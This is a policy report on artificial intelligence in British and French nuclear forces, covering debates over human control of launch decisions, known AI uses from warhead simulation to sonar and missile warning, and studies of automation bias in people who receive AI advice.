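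The ministry gives a better reply elsewhere in its response to the Lords, where it discusses military AI in general. It says that humans are involved throughout a system's life. Qualified people decide what the software is for, test it, limit what it may do and train its operators, who should be able to override it. On this account, the Prime Minister's decision is only the last of many human checks. The 2022 commitment also covers actions that inform a decision, so Britain and France could say they had addressed the objection before anyone raised it. They would still have to show that the earlier checks exist in the nuclear system and are good enough.

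### Limits by function, by risk or case by case

The critics who reject "a human in the loop" as sufficient would not all draw the limits in the same place.

Su and colleagues would set limits on AI by function. All nuclear-armed states would first promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. They would then tell one another which systems worried them most and agree red lines for advanced AI in particular command or delivery systems. National rules would cover related systems, such as missile defences and underwater or space-based sensors. A ban on advanced AI in a given system would still make sense as the technology changed, whereas limits based on a model's technical features soon go out of date.

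Saltini would set limits on AI by level of risk. Her assessment covers the model's own strengths and weaknesses, its role in or near the command system, and the human control and back-up around it. Her threshold is that a failure of the AI must never have catastrophic consequences. An image-recognition model would be high-risk if it fed an early-warning system and nobody verified its output, but the same model could be useful if engineers had largely dealt with hacking and false detections and another system did the same job independently. She addressed her advice to the European Union, which includes France but no longer Britain. She asked it to commission research that the five nuclear-weapon states could use to agree thresholds.

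Lin would decide case by case, guided by five principles. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command, and "meaningful human control" is a better test than a human in the loop. Nobody can judge AI separately from a country's forces and doctrine. Treaties to limit it are unlikely because states could not verify them, but each state can restrain itself. Finally, AI can strengthen human control, for example by helping to identify people who should not have access to the weapons. For self-restraint he gives six signs that an application is less risky:

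- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against known facts;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- something independent of the AI can prevent the worst results if it fails.

By these tests, software that predicts when a submarine pump will wear out is a good candidate, while software that recommends a military response in a crisis is a poor one.

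The differences are clearer for software that detects missile launches in satellite images:

| Proposal | Would it allow the software? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban, from the Lords committee | No, if it is part of the nuclear command system | Intelligence from outside the system can still use AI |
| Red lines by function, from Su and colleagues | Not if states put early warning behind a red line | States have to agree which systems to include |
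| Risk thresholds, from Saltini | Yes, if independent checks would catch a false alarm or a missed launch | Somebody has to estimate the risk of a very rare failure |
| Case by case, from Lin | Possibly, if the old system still works and people have time to check | Each government judges its own software |

Lin's approach is the easiest for Britain or France to adopt, because neither would need anyone else's agreement. But he gives no rule for weighing the signs against each other. He says they measure different things, and an application makes more sense the more of them it shows. Launch-detection software could score well on several and still contribute to a war. Saltini's threshold avoids this problem, because under it no number of advantages makes up for a possible catastrophe. However, it requires far more testing.

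Lin's advice to consider a country's forces as a whole matters particularly for Britain and France. He notes that a state could reduce the danger of false alarms by giving up missiles in silos, which it might otherwise launch on warning. Britain and France have none. A false alarm would still frighten their leaders, but the same detection software would be less dangerous in either country than in one that might launch within minutes.

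### The case for more automation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, draw the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, their 2019 article in the online journal *War on the Rocks*, argues that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave the United States less and less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the orders. If these steps take longer than the missiles' flight, an enemy might hope to kill the president before he or she can reply.

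Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen beforehand. They called it a "dead hand", after a Soviet system for sending launch orders once an attack had destroyed the leadership. On this argument, automation makes an attack less likely because an enemy would know that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

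Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 article, unless a response chosen in advance counts as the human decision. Even then, the software would have to determine whether the attack was real. A mistake like the American false alarm of 1979, when data from a training tape was taken for a real attack, could then start a war because nobody would be in a position to check the data.

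Johnson gave the Lords committee a milder version of the argument when he described an American debate. A bill in Congress would have denied federal money for any automated nuclear launch without "meaningful human control". According to UK Parliament's transcript, he said its opponents made three points. The bill would weaken deterrence by holding back faster data processing. It would leave less time for the president, who has about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian missile, or as little as 15 if a submarine fires it. It would also give up a bargaining chip, because Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate over AI that the United States had already renounced.

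Johnson found this last point "quite reasonable and persuasive". The other two are weaker, because the bill as he described it restricted launches but not information processing, so software could still have helped a president understand an attack. King conceded to the same committee that delegating launch in advance might strengthen deterrence for a while, but thought it would ultimately make accidental nuclear use more likely.

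It is unclear whether any British or French author defends automatic retaliation. Some of the strongest British supporters of military AI explicitly rule it out. In the April 2024 debate, Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed" but insisted on human control of nuclear weapons, citing Petrov as the reason. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Hamilton of Epsom, who feared that Britain would fall behind its enemies, took the same view of nuclear weapons.

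Parts of the American argument do have British and French equivalents. Earl Attlee, discussing conventional war, said in the same debate that a country fighting for survival would have to use fully autonomous drones if the enemy jammed its links to them. If an attack cut Britain's links to its submarines, the captains would turn to the letters of last resort, so a person would still act. In France, the defence ethics committee accepts more automation when an attack leaves people too little time to respond, but its opinion does not mention nuclear weapons.

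Some people in Britain also support using AI to help with warnings. The Earl of Erroll suggested that AI might spot a false alarm more easily than people do, but added that "it might have done the opposite" and concluded that a person must be able to intervene. Messmer also sees promise in AI for early warning but wants leaders to keep it out of launch decisions. Both are arguments for decision support, which the official British and French position already allows.

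A system fast enough to replace the leader would also be too fast for anyone else to supervise. Keith Dear, another witness to the Lords committee, described financial markets in which trades take 0.004 seconds and the safeguards are also automatic. He called this "machines guarding machines" in evidence published by UK Parliament. He was not discussing nuclear weapons, but a launch system that worked at that speed would need the same arrangement, which the 2022 commitment would forbid.

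### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, starting with what AI already does in the British and French nuclear systems. A ban would require few changes today if no AI helps inform nuclear decisions, but if AI already sorts warnings or intelligence, ministers would have to remove it or explain why it is safe. Lin says it is not publicly known how any country uses AI for a specific task in nuclear command.

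It is also uncertain whether leaders and officers will still exercise their own judgement when they use good software. The official position depends on their being able to reject its advice, even when that advice is presented with high confidence. Researchers can partly test this by experiment. Limits on particular uses may be enough if people usually catch the software's errors. If they usually defer to it, requiring final human approval protects nobody, and the case for a ban becomes much stronger.

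Lowther and McGiffin's argument works only if a country really has little time to respond to an attack. It loses most of its force for a country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later, as Britain and France say theirs can. It would regain some if new sensors could find the submarines, or if an attack destroyed every means of sending them orders.

Finally, the critics disagree about whether a promise is worth making if nobody can check it. Lin argues that inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and that a determined state could disguise that code. Su and colleagues consider such access practically impossible for nuclear weapons. King thought that an agreement among all nuclear-armed states would reduce risks and build confidence even without verification. The UN General Assembly has since taken up the subject in resolution 80/23.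 If Lin is right, a treaty would rest on trust, but Britain and France could still have their own systems inspected by independent experts with security clearance.

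## What AI is known to do in and around the nuclear forces

Neither Britain nor France has published a full list of the AI in and around its nuclear forces. Public information comes from scientific journals, spending plans, announcements by partner laboratories and some press reports. Most is known about the physics of warheads, where scientists want to publish. Secrecy increases closer to a launch decision, so the amount of public evidence is a poor guide to how much AI is in use.

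Each use below therefore has a grade. "Officially confirmed" means a government, a state agency or its partner has described the work. "Reported" means journalists or companies have. "Inferred" means known facts make the use likely, although nobody has confirmed it. "Unknown" means public information does not show whether the software is in use.

The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) sorts the uses of AI in nuclear command into three areas: strategic warning, which includes early-warning systems, intelligence and surveillance; adaptive targeting, which includes weapon guidance; and decision support, which includes collecting, analysing and communicating data. The table adds work outside the command system and is ordered from the use furthest from a launch decision to the closest.

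| Function | What the software does, and who runs it | Stage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead science | Speeds up physics simulations, for France's CEA | Published research | Officially confirmed |
| | Machine learning and X-ray imaging, for Britain's AWE | Joint research | Officially confirmed |
| | Helps guarantee a warhead now in service | Not public | Unknown |
| Maintenance and building | Predicts faults in submarines, for both navies | Not public | Inferred |
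| Protecting submarines | Helps find hostile submarines, for the Royal Navy (Atlantic Bastion) | Early development | Officially confirmed; the benefit to missile submarines is inferred |
| Sonar analysis | Sorts underwater recordings, for the French navy | Trials | Reported |
| | Sorts underwater surveillance data, for the British forces | Funded in 2026 | Officially confirmed |
| Intelligence and images | Combines reports and analyses images, for both countries' forces | In development | Officially confirmed; the link to nuclear decisions is inferred |
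| Missile warning | Supports British air and missile defence (NEXUS) | Being bought | Officially confirmed |
| | Analyses alerts in the Franco-German JEWEL scheme | JEWEL is planned | Unknown |
| Planning and targeting | Drafts or compares nuclear strike plans | Not public | Unknown |
| Communications | Routes or protects nuclear orders | Not public | Unknown |

### Designing warheads without testing them

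France carried out its last nuclear test in 1996. Britain and France have both ratified the treaty that bans such tests, so each must show by other means that a new warhead will work. In France, the military applications division of the CEA, the state atomic energy commission, is responsible for this. Its Simulation programme combines weapons physics, supercomputer calculations and laboratory experiments, according to the CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026).

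Vincenzo Salvetti, then the division's director, described the calculations to deputies in June 2021. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Vincenzo Salvetti* (2021), everything from the first spark to the release of nuclear energy takes a few tens of millionths of a second. The computer divides the weapon into cells well under a millimetre across and the time into steps shorter than a billionth of a second, then calculates what happens in each cell at each step. Smaller cells and shorter steps make the result more accurate but the calculation slower. In the primary, the first stage of the weapon, a plutonium core implodes. The division allows about a week for one calculation of this stage, because designers could not finish a warhead on schedule if each result took a month.

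The scientists check their programs against France's 210 past tests. They enter the known geometry of an old device, run the calculation and compare the predicted energy with the energy the real explosion released. They use the difference to judge how far to trust the program. Salvetti said that with only 45 tests, Britain's total, he would have less freedom to propose new designs.

Machine learning can shorten such calculations when one part of the physics takes up most of the computer's time. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating hypersonic reentry simulations using deep learning-based hybridization (with guarantees)*, give a worked example. Most of the team worked at the CEA's Cesta centre near Bordeaux. They simulated air flowing around a sphere that enters the atmosphere at sixteen times the speed of sound:

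1. The original program divides the air into cells. It calculates how the gas moves, then works out in each cell how the heat behind the shock wave changes the chemistry. It repeats both steps until the answer settles. Even with a single reaction between nitrogen and oxygen, the chemistry makes the simulation about fifty times slower.
2. The researchers ran the chemistry program separately, which is cheap, to build up a large collection of examples. Each example pairs the state of the gas, such as its density and energy, with the resulting pressure, temperature and mixture.
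3. They trained a neural network on these examples. A neural network is a machine learning model that passes numbers through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts those calculations until the outputs match the examples.
4. They put the network in place of the chemistry program. It handles all the cells in one batch, whereas the original has to work through them one by one.

The simulation took 220 seconds instead of 4,090. Leaving out the chemistry cut the time to 81 seconds, but by one measure it made the error in the pressure on the sphere more than 100,000 times larger.

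Engineers who must guarantee a result need more than a small error in one test, so the researchers ran two further checks. First, they started the original program from the network's answer. The program needed only another 163 seconds to settle, making 383 seconds in all, and its final answer was as accurate as it would have been without the network. Second, they varied the sphere's speed by up to five per cent across forty runs. The network's error was smaller than the errors caused by the cell size and by uncertainty about the exact speed.

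The link from the sphere to a warhead is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A slide presentation by the CEA (2025) names Cesta as the architect of French nuclear warheads and the centre that guarantees their performance, and a warhead must survive re-entry. CEA's *Apprentissage automatique Intelligence artificielle* (2024), the November 2024 issue of the military division's scientific journal, was devoted to machine learning and included an article by four members of the same team on speeding up re-entry programs. Other articles covered materials, new explosives and simulations that combine several kinds of physics. It is unknown whether warhead designers use these networks in their daily work.

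The first check would be hard to apply to the explosion itself. It works for the sphere because the flow settles into a steady state, and the original program can correct a poor starting point along the way. An implosion never settles, so an error in the first millionth of a second would affect everything after it. Designers would probably have to rely on the second check and show that the network's error was small compared with the other errors. A network trained on a program's output also reproduces that program's mistakes, so the old test results remain indispensable.

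Networks are also less reliable outside the conditions in their training data. Radureau's astrophysics thesis, *Machine learning for radiative hydrodynamics in astrophysics* (2026), applied them to gas so hot that its own radiation changes how it moves. One network cut the computation needed for a slow part of the calculation by a factor of 3,000, with excellent accuracy. Other networks, which had the equations of physics built into their training, were supposed to continue a simulation beyond the period it covered. They managed this for ordinary shock waves but struggled once radiation was involved. The thesis was not weapons work, but Radureau has since joined the CEA's military division and is still working on the problem, according to the conference listing for *Using artificial intelligence to extrapolate radiative shock simulations* (Radureau, Comport and colleagues).

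The division has been interested in the method for several years. Gilles Kluth, one of its physicists, spent time at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, using neural networks to speed up simulations of laser fusion. In *Neural Networks for NLTE*, Kluth, Humbird and colleagues (2020) presented the work as a proof of concept and hoped it would also allow simulations to include more detailed physics that then required too much computing. Kluth later co-wrote an article on AI and turbulence for another issue of the division's journal. The CEA acknowledges, in a caption to one of its simulations, that turbulence between materials of different densities is part of how a nuclear weapon works.

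France wants faster and more accurate calculations partly so that it can build lighter warheads. Salvetti explained that the first warhead it guaranteed by simulation, in service since 2009, had a deliberately "robust" design that stayed well away from the point where it might fail. That margin adds weight and length. Designers can reduce both if they know more precisely where that point lies, and faster programs let them run many more variations to find it. But a hidden error in a network could make them overestimate how precisely they know it, and they would cut the margin too far.

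### X-ray images of an implosion

AI may also help with the experiments that check the simulations. At Epure, a laboratory in Burgundy, scientists set off an implosion inside a sealed vessel, without a nuclear explosion, and take X-ray images of the core. The core moves at several kilometres a second, so each exposure lasts about sixty billionths of a second. The scientists use the images to measure the speed of the implosion and the shape of the cavity inside, which together determine the energy of the primary.

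Until recently, Epure could take images from only one direction. Its first experiment with three directions took place at the end of 2025, according to *Chocs avancées* (2026), the annual review of CEA's military division. Three is still very few for reconstructing an object in three dimensions. Hospitals face a milder form of this problem when they try to reduce a patient's exposure to X-rays, so the division's researchers tested their AI method on chest scans. The method used nine angles, compared with about a thousand for the reference images.

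Generative models can fill such gaps with structures that were never there. At Epure, an invented edge on the cavity could make a faulty simulation look correct. To avoid this, the researchers combined two techniques, one that favours plausible shapes and needs no training, and one that learns from a few dozen example scans. They reported good reconstructions without invented structures. The CEA expects the method to help at Epure but says that further work must establish how much. This officially confirms the French intention to use it, but the benefit for weapons is still unproven.

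Britain paid for half of Epure and helps run it, but each country keeps its own designs and results. AWE, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, is responsible for Britain's warheads and has its own project on a similar problem. It set out with the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, to investigate machine learning and the detailed reconstruction of objects from X-rays. The Hartree Centre's undated announcement, *AWE launches new centre of excellence in scientific computing*, quotes AWE's science director as saying the collaboration will support the UK's deterrent. The announcement confirms that there is research, but not that it has produced a finished tool.

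AWE has much the same reason as the CEA to want better simulations. Its next warhead, Astraea, will be the first that Britain puts into service without a live nuclear test (Lisa West, *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*, 2025). Britain is developing it in coordination with the American W93 warhead, and the two will share some non-nuclear parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes AI and machine learning as essential to certifying American warheads without underground tests. Given these ties, AWE probably uses machine learning in its simulations too, but this is an inference from American practice.

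Warhead science has little direct bearing on the 2022 commitment. A designer's mistake would take years to reach a submarine, and many people could find it first. It would affect a leader's decision only if the leader had been wrongly told that a weapon was reliable.

### Keeping submarines in working order

Predictive maintenance is a common use of AI in industry. Sensors record a pump's vibration and temperature, and a model trained on earlier pumps estimates when a bearing will wear out. Engineers can then replace the bearing in port so that it doesn't fail on patrol. During construction, similar software could compare images of welds and point inspectors to the doubtful ones.

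It is reasonable to infer that both countries use or plan to use such tools for their submarines. The British agency that buys and supports submarines has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, which suggests that it uses AI or expects to. France's first military AI strategy, in 2019, included logistics and maintenance. Neither fact shows which tools, if any, are used for the missile submarines. The evidence for robots at AWE is also weak. According to Heriot-Watt University's *An awesome partnership*, AWE was exploring work on AI, automation and robotics with a research centre in Edinburgh, but this does not show that it uses robots to handle warheads.

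The CEA has gone further in applying AI to the equipment that supports its warhead work. Its 2024 journal issue includes articles on using machine learning to monitor supercomputers and to automate tasks at the Laser Mégajoule, a giant laser that reproduces some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

A wrong prediction about a pump would usually waste money or time. It would matter more if it brought a submarine home early when no other was ready to replace it, because each country promises to keep at least one at sea.

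### Atlantic Bastion

Atlantic Bastion is the Royal Navy's plan to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic and protect the cables and pipelines on the seabed. The Strategic Defence Review set it out in June 2025. The navy intends to link warships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels in a network, and the Ministry of Defence has confirmed that AI will help detect submarines from the sounds these craft collect. The full network does not yet exist, but the 2026 investment plan pays for related work, including uncrewed vessels and software that sorts underwater surveillance data.

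Atlantic Bastion is a conventional plan, but British missile submarines would almost certainly benefit from it. They all leave from the same base on the Clyde, so a Russian submarine could wait nearby and try to follow one out to sea. If the navy knows where the Russian submarine is, it can chase that submarine off or send the British one by another route. The officer planning that route would rely on Atlantic Bastion's picture of the ocean, including any mistakes its software made.

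### How a model classifies an underwater sound

Analysts at CIRA, the French navy's centre for interpreting underwater sound in Toulon, study recordings from ships and submarines and keep a library of the sounds that different vessels make. French press reports in 2024 described trials there of AI from Preligens, a company that Safran later bought and renamed Safran.AI. The software picks out the parts of a long recording that deserve an analyst's attention. It is not known how far the navy has extended the trials since then.

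The details of the French software are secret, but such systems generally work similarly. An underwater microphone turns changes in water pressure into an electrical signal. A computer cuts the signal into short slices and calculates how much energy each slice contains at each pitch. It then lines up the slices to form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A machine running steadily appears as a continuous line, and a passing whale as a curve.

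A ship's propeller leaves a particularly useful line. If it has five blades and turns twice a second, the blades disturb the water ten times a second and produce a line at 10 hertz. Engines, pumps and gears add lines of their own. Developers train a neural network on thousands of spectrograms that analysts have already labelled as, for example, a trawler, a tanker or a particular class of submarine. The network then gives each label a score for a new recording, perhaps 0.7 for the trawler, 0.2 for the tanker and 0.1 for the submarine.

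These scores can be misleading because many networks divide a total of one among only the labels they were trained on. If a recording comes from a new kind of submarine that has no label, the network may still give most of the total to "trawler". Developers can add a check for unfamiliar sounds, but they have few recordings of the quietest submarines to test it on.

The rarity of submarines causes another problem. Suppose a day's recordings yield 10,000 clips, ten of which contain a submarine. If the software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest, an analyst receives about 109 clips, only nine of which contain a submarine. This still saves a great deal of work, since nobody could listen closely to all 10,000, but the tenth submarine clip is left among nearly 9,900 that nobody plans to hear.

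Missile submarines use sonar to avoid other vessels, so a better library or a faster classifier would probably help them and the rest of the fleet. A classifier on board would have a more immediate effect than one in Toulon, because a captain who believed that a hostile submarine was following might change course or delay listening for a message. It is unknown whether French or British missile submarines carry such software.

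### Intelligence and missile warning

Britain and France have officially confirmed that they are developing AI for intelligence, Britain through Taskforce RAID and France through AMIAD. A model trained on satellite images might count the aircraft at a bomber base each morning and alert an analyst when the number changes. Nobody has confirmed that the results reach leaders when they consider nuclear matters, but it is a strong inference, because an agency that found signs of a nuclear attack would be expected to pass them on, whatever software it had used.

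Missile warning is closer to a launch decision because a leader learns from it that an attack may already be under way. The British evidence here is about a related task, the air and missile defence that NEXUS will support. Britain hosts the early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which warns the British and American governments of ballistic missiles. It is unknown whether machine learning processes the radar's detections. Because the two countries share warning data, AI in the American part of the network could also affect what a Prime Minister is told.

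France and Germany are still planning JEWEL, their officially confirmed joint early-warning scheme, and the published plans do not specify whether its command centre will use AI. Ordinary rule-based software could combine the satellite and radar observations, though a machine learning model might be better at picking out a faint missile.

More sensitive software detects more real missiles but also raises more false alarms. Su and colleagues warn that the fear of missing an attack, particularly a fast or stealthy one, could push governments to adopt more AI. They add that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, although nobody has yet linked it directly to the sensor networks that some of them are building for launch on warning.

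### Plans, targets and orders

Both countries have confirmed that they use AI for conventional planning and targeting. It is unknown whether either uses machine learning to compare nuclear strike options or to work out how to get a warhead past enemy defences. Britain intends Project FRONTIER to supply decision support at every level of secrecy, so nuclear planners could in principle use it. French journalists have reported that the French navy uses Mistral's technology to plan missions, but have not made clear whether those missions include submarine patrols.

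A ballistic missile follows a trajectory that its crew sets before launch, so it has little need for AI to guide it to a fixed target. Machine learning is more useful in a cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere and may have to recognise terrain or avoid defences. France's air-launched nuclear missile, the ASMPA-R, is broadly of this type, but its guidance software is secret.

The last step is communications, which carry the order once the leader has decided. AI could reroute messages around damaged transmitters, clean up a weak radio signal or look for intruders in the network. Many civilian network operators already use machine learning to look for intruders, so the military networks plausibly do too. It is not known whether this extends to the links that carry nuclear orders. The engineers preparing ANUBIS, the successor to France's shared RAMSES network, will have to decide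 how much of its conventional and nuclear traffic to automate.

British ministers' refusal to give details about AI in nuclear operations is compatible with extensive use, a few trials, or no use at all. Officials would have reason to give the same answer in each case, because changing it when the facts changed would reveal what they were doing.

### From a conventional tool to a nuclear decision

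Most of the confirmed programmes serve conventional forces, and the people who bought them may not have considered nuclear weapons when doing so. The programmes' output can still inform a nuclear decision, because conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, networks and senior staff.

In an imaginary war in the Baltic, a British drone films a column of military vehicles. Recognition software labels one of them as a launcher for a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The label appears on a shared map, where an allied headquarters sees it beside similar reports from a satellite. Another program summarises the day's intelligence and writes that nuclear-capable missiles are moving towards the front. The Chief of the Defence Staff reads the summary and briefs the Prime Minister, who has to decide whether the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike.

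If the vehicle was a fuel lorry, the mistake has passed through several systems without anyone looking at the original film. The team that approved the recognition software would have considered the harm from attacking the wrong vehicle, but had little reason to think about misleading a Prime Minister, because the software was for choosing conventional targets. Two reports on the map may also seem to confirm each other even though the same model produced both labels.

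The French chief of the defence staff has a similar double role. Forward deterrence would also bring in European partners' conventional forces. A partner might use its own AI to find the air defences along a French bomber's route. France would still decide whether to send the bomber, but its information about whether the bomber could get through would depend partly on foreign software.

Aircraft are another connection between AI and the nuclear forces, because France uses Rafales for both conventional and nuclear missions. If engineers added a machine learning aid for identifying enemy radars to the whole fleet, it would be available during a nuclear raid unless somebody removed it or switched it off. The same will apply to Britain when it begins flying F-35As in NATO's nuclear mission.

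A conventional weapon that uses AI can also force the other side to decide whether it is under nuclear attack. Su and colleagues describe how India fired conventional BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

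Britain and France could interrupt these connections by giving nuclear staff the original images as well as the summaries, marking every judgement that came from a machine, or having a second team work without the software. Either country may already do so in secret. France has a dedicated operations centre for its nuclear forces, so specialists there could check information from the conventional forces. They would still need the original film or radar track to discover that the reported launcher was a lorry.

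## Whether leaders keep control when AI prepares their information

If a report says that nuclear missiles are moving towards the front when the original film shows a fuel lorry, the Prime Minister who reads it still makes the final decision. Whether this amounts to control depends on how the evidence was handled beforehand. This is why the 2022 commitment also covers actions that inform a decision. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Christopher King, the UN disarmament official, told the Lords committee that even when people control the use of the weapons, they must receive accurate information and have the longest possible time to decide. AI could make the information more or less accurate, and the time to decide longer or shorter.

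### From 6,000 reports to one decision

In a hypothetical crisis, a rival state's nuclear bombers leave their usual base overnight, and the Prime Minister wants to know whether an attack is coming. British agencies have collected 6,000 reports since midnight, and software selects the 40 that look most relevant. It leaves out a local notice that the bombers' runway is closing for repairs, because the notice mentions neither aircraft nor weapons. Omissions like this are especially hard to catch, because a leader can question a doubtful report but has no reason to ask for one that nobody has mentioned.

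Another program classifies objects in satellite images and labels several trailers at the new airfield as nuclear weapon transporters. Saltini points out that image models sometimes detect things that are not there. Here the trailers are real, but the model gives its label a confidence score of only 0.6. If the map shows the label without the score, its users may not realize that the identification is uncertain.

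A language model then condenses the 40 reports into one page. Where an analyst wrote that the rival "may be preparing" to load weapons, the summary reads "is preparing". Three agencies had reported the same intercepted call, and the model describes them as "several sources". A hurried human editor might have made the same changes, but the Prime Minister's staff could ask the editor why.

The software then recommends raising the readiness of the British submarines. Officers start discussing how to do this and stop asking whether the bombers are a threat. If they ask why the software made the recommendation, they may not get a reliable answer. Saltini writes that researchers can make some models easier to interpret, but that this reduces performance. A ministry might therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one its officers can interpret more easily.

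Time pressure makes all these errors harder to correct. Finding the original image and ringing the analyst who wrote "may" would take half an hour, and nobody will do that if the air force thinks the bombers could be within range in twenty minutes. The Prime Minister must then approve the recommendation or find a reason to reject it, and the best reason is in the runway notice that the software left out at the start.

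Small errors add up. If selection, classification, summary and recommendation are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. People can improve on that figure if someone at each step can check the material from the step before. In the fully automated chain that Lin imagines in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, nobody can do this, although a human still makes the decision.

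### What a single alarm is worth

Classification errors can mislead people even when the software works as its makers promised. In an example with invented numbers, a missile-warning system makes regular checks, and an attack is under way during one in a million of them. The system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of peaceful checks.

In 100 million checks there are 100 attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 99,999,900 checks are peaceful, and 0.1 per cent of them, or about 100,000, produce a false alarm. The duty officer therefore sees about 100,099 alarms, of which 99 are real. As a formula:

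chance that an alarm is real = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099

The probability that the detected attack is real is about one in a thousand. A President who is told, truthfully, that "a system that catches 99 per cent of attacks has detected one" is likely to conclude that an attack is 99 per cent certain.

The example overstates the share of alarms that would be real. If the system made one check a minute, one attack in a million checks would mean a nuclear attack about every two years, and attacks are much rarer than that. The system would also raise one or two false alarms a day, and a crew that had dismissed hundreds of them might dismiss a real alarm.

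An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm deserves more weight. If an attack were under way during one in every thousand checks, about half of all alarms would be real. How seriously leaders should take an alarm therefore depends on how likely they already thought an attack was, which they judge partly from intelligence summaries. A Prime Minister who had read the misleading page about the bombers would give the alarm too much weight, even if nothing was wrong with the warning system.

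An alarm is much more likely to be real if an independent system confirms it. Suppose a second system is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, and officers report an attack only if both systems detect one. The second system confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms. It also confirms 0.1 per cent of the first system's 100,000 false alarms, or 100. About half the confirmed alarms are therefore real. With a third such system, almost all the alarms confirmed by all three are real.

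| Systems that must agree | Real attacks reported, out of 100 | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | about 100,000 | one in a thousand |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 98 | about 100 | about half |
| Three, with unrelated errors | 97 | about 0.1 | 99.9 per cent |
| Two, when a tenth of the first system's false alarms also fool the second | 98 | about 10,090 | one in a hundred |

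Each extra system slightly increases the risk of missing a real attack. The greater danger, shown in the last row, is that two systems might share a cause of error because their developers trained them on the same simulated launches or because both observe the same cloud. If the second system wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, 10,000 get through, and that system has lost most of its value.

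Saltini recommends redundant systems alongside AI, but judging by the arithmetic, redundancy helps only to the extent that the systems fail for different reasons. A second copy of the same model would add almost nothing. In the American false alarm of November 1979, an extreme case, more software reading the same training tape would have confirmed the false warning. A telephone call to a radar crew would have been a better check, because the crew's own screens would have been empty.

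### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The second check is often a person, but a person who has already seen the machine's answer is not an independent check. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how readily people change their minds, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 each in Britain and France. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile.

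After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

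Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the researchers put the rate at 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They think that people with some knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it, while experts know when to doubt it.

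Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The main results also combine all nine countries, so they do not show whether British or French participants behaved differently. The participants were members of the public, doing a task that Horowitz and Kahn note would normally be done by fairly junior military staff.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested a group more like the people who would use such systems. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

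In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

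They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was a more common problem than excessive trust. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because the researchers seem to have counted every trial with AI advice, including those where correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should have been about 519 such trials, and the researchers analysed 516.

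The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they did not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it shifts responsibility to whoever certifies the software, because officers who have learned to trust tested systems will also trust one that passed the wrong tests.

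Military education may explain why the cadets did better, though the comparison cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people have become more familiar with AI since. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey.

A national leader would be in a harder position than the cadets. In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the advice against the picture in front of them, but a Prime Minister with a one-page summary has nothing to check it against. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether they fail to act when software doesn't alert them, which is how the Prime Minister in the bomber crisis missed the runway notice.

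Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a warning system had been right for ten years, its operators would therefore be less likely to notice when it was wrong. Having people in the loop did not stop American Patriot missile batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, as Messmer notes. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

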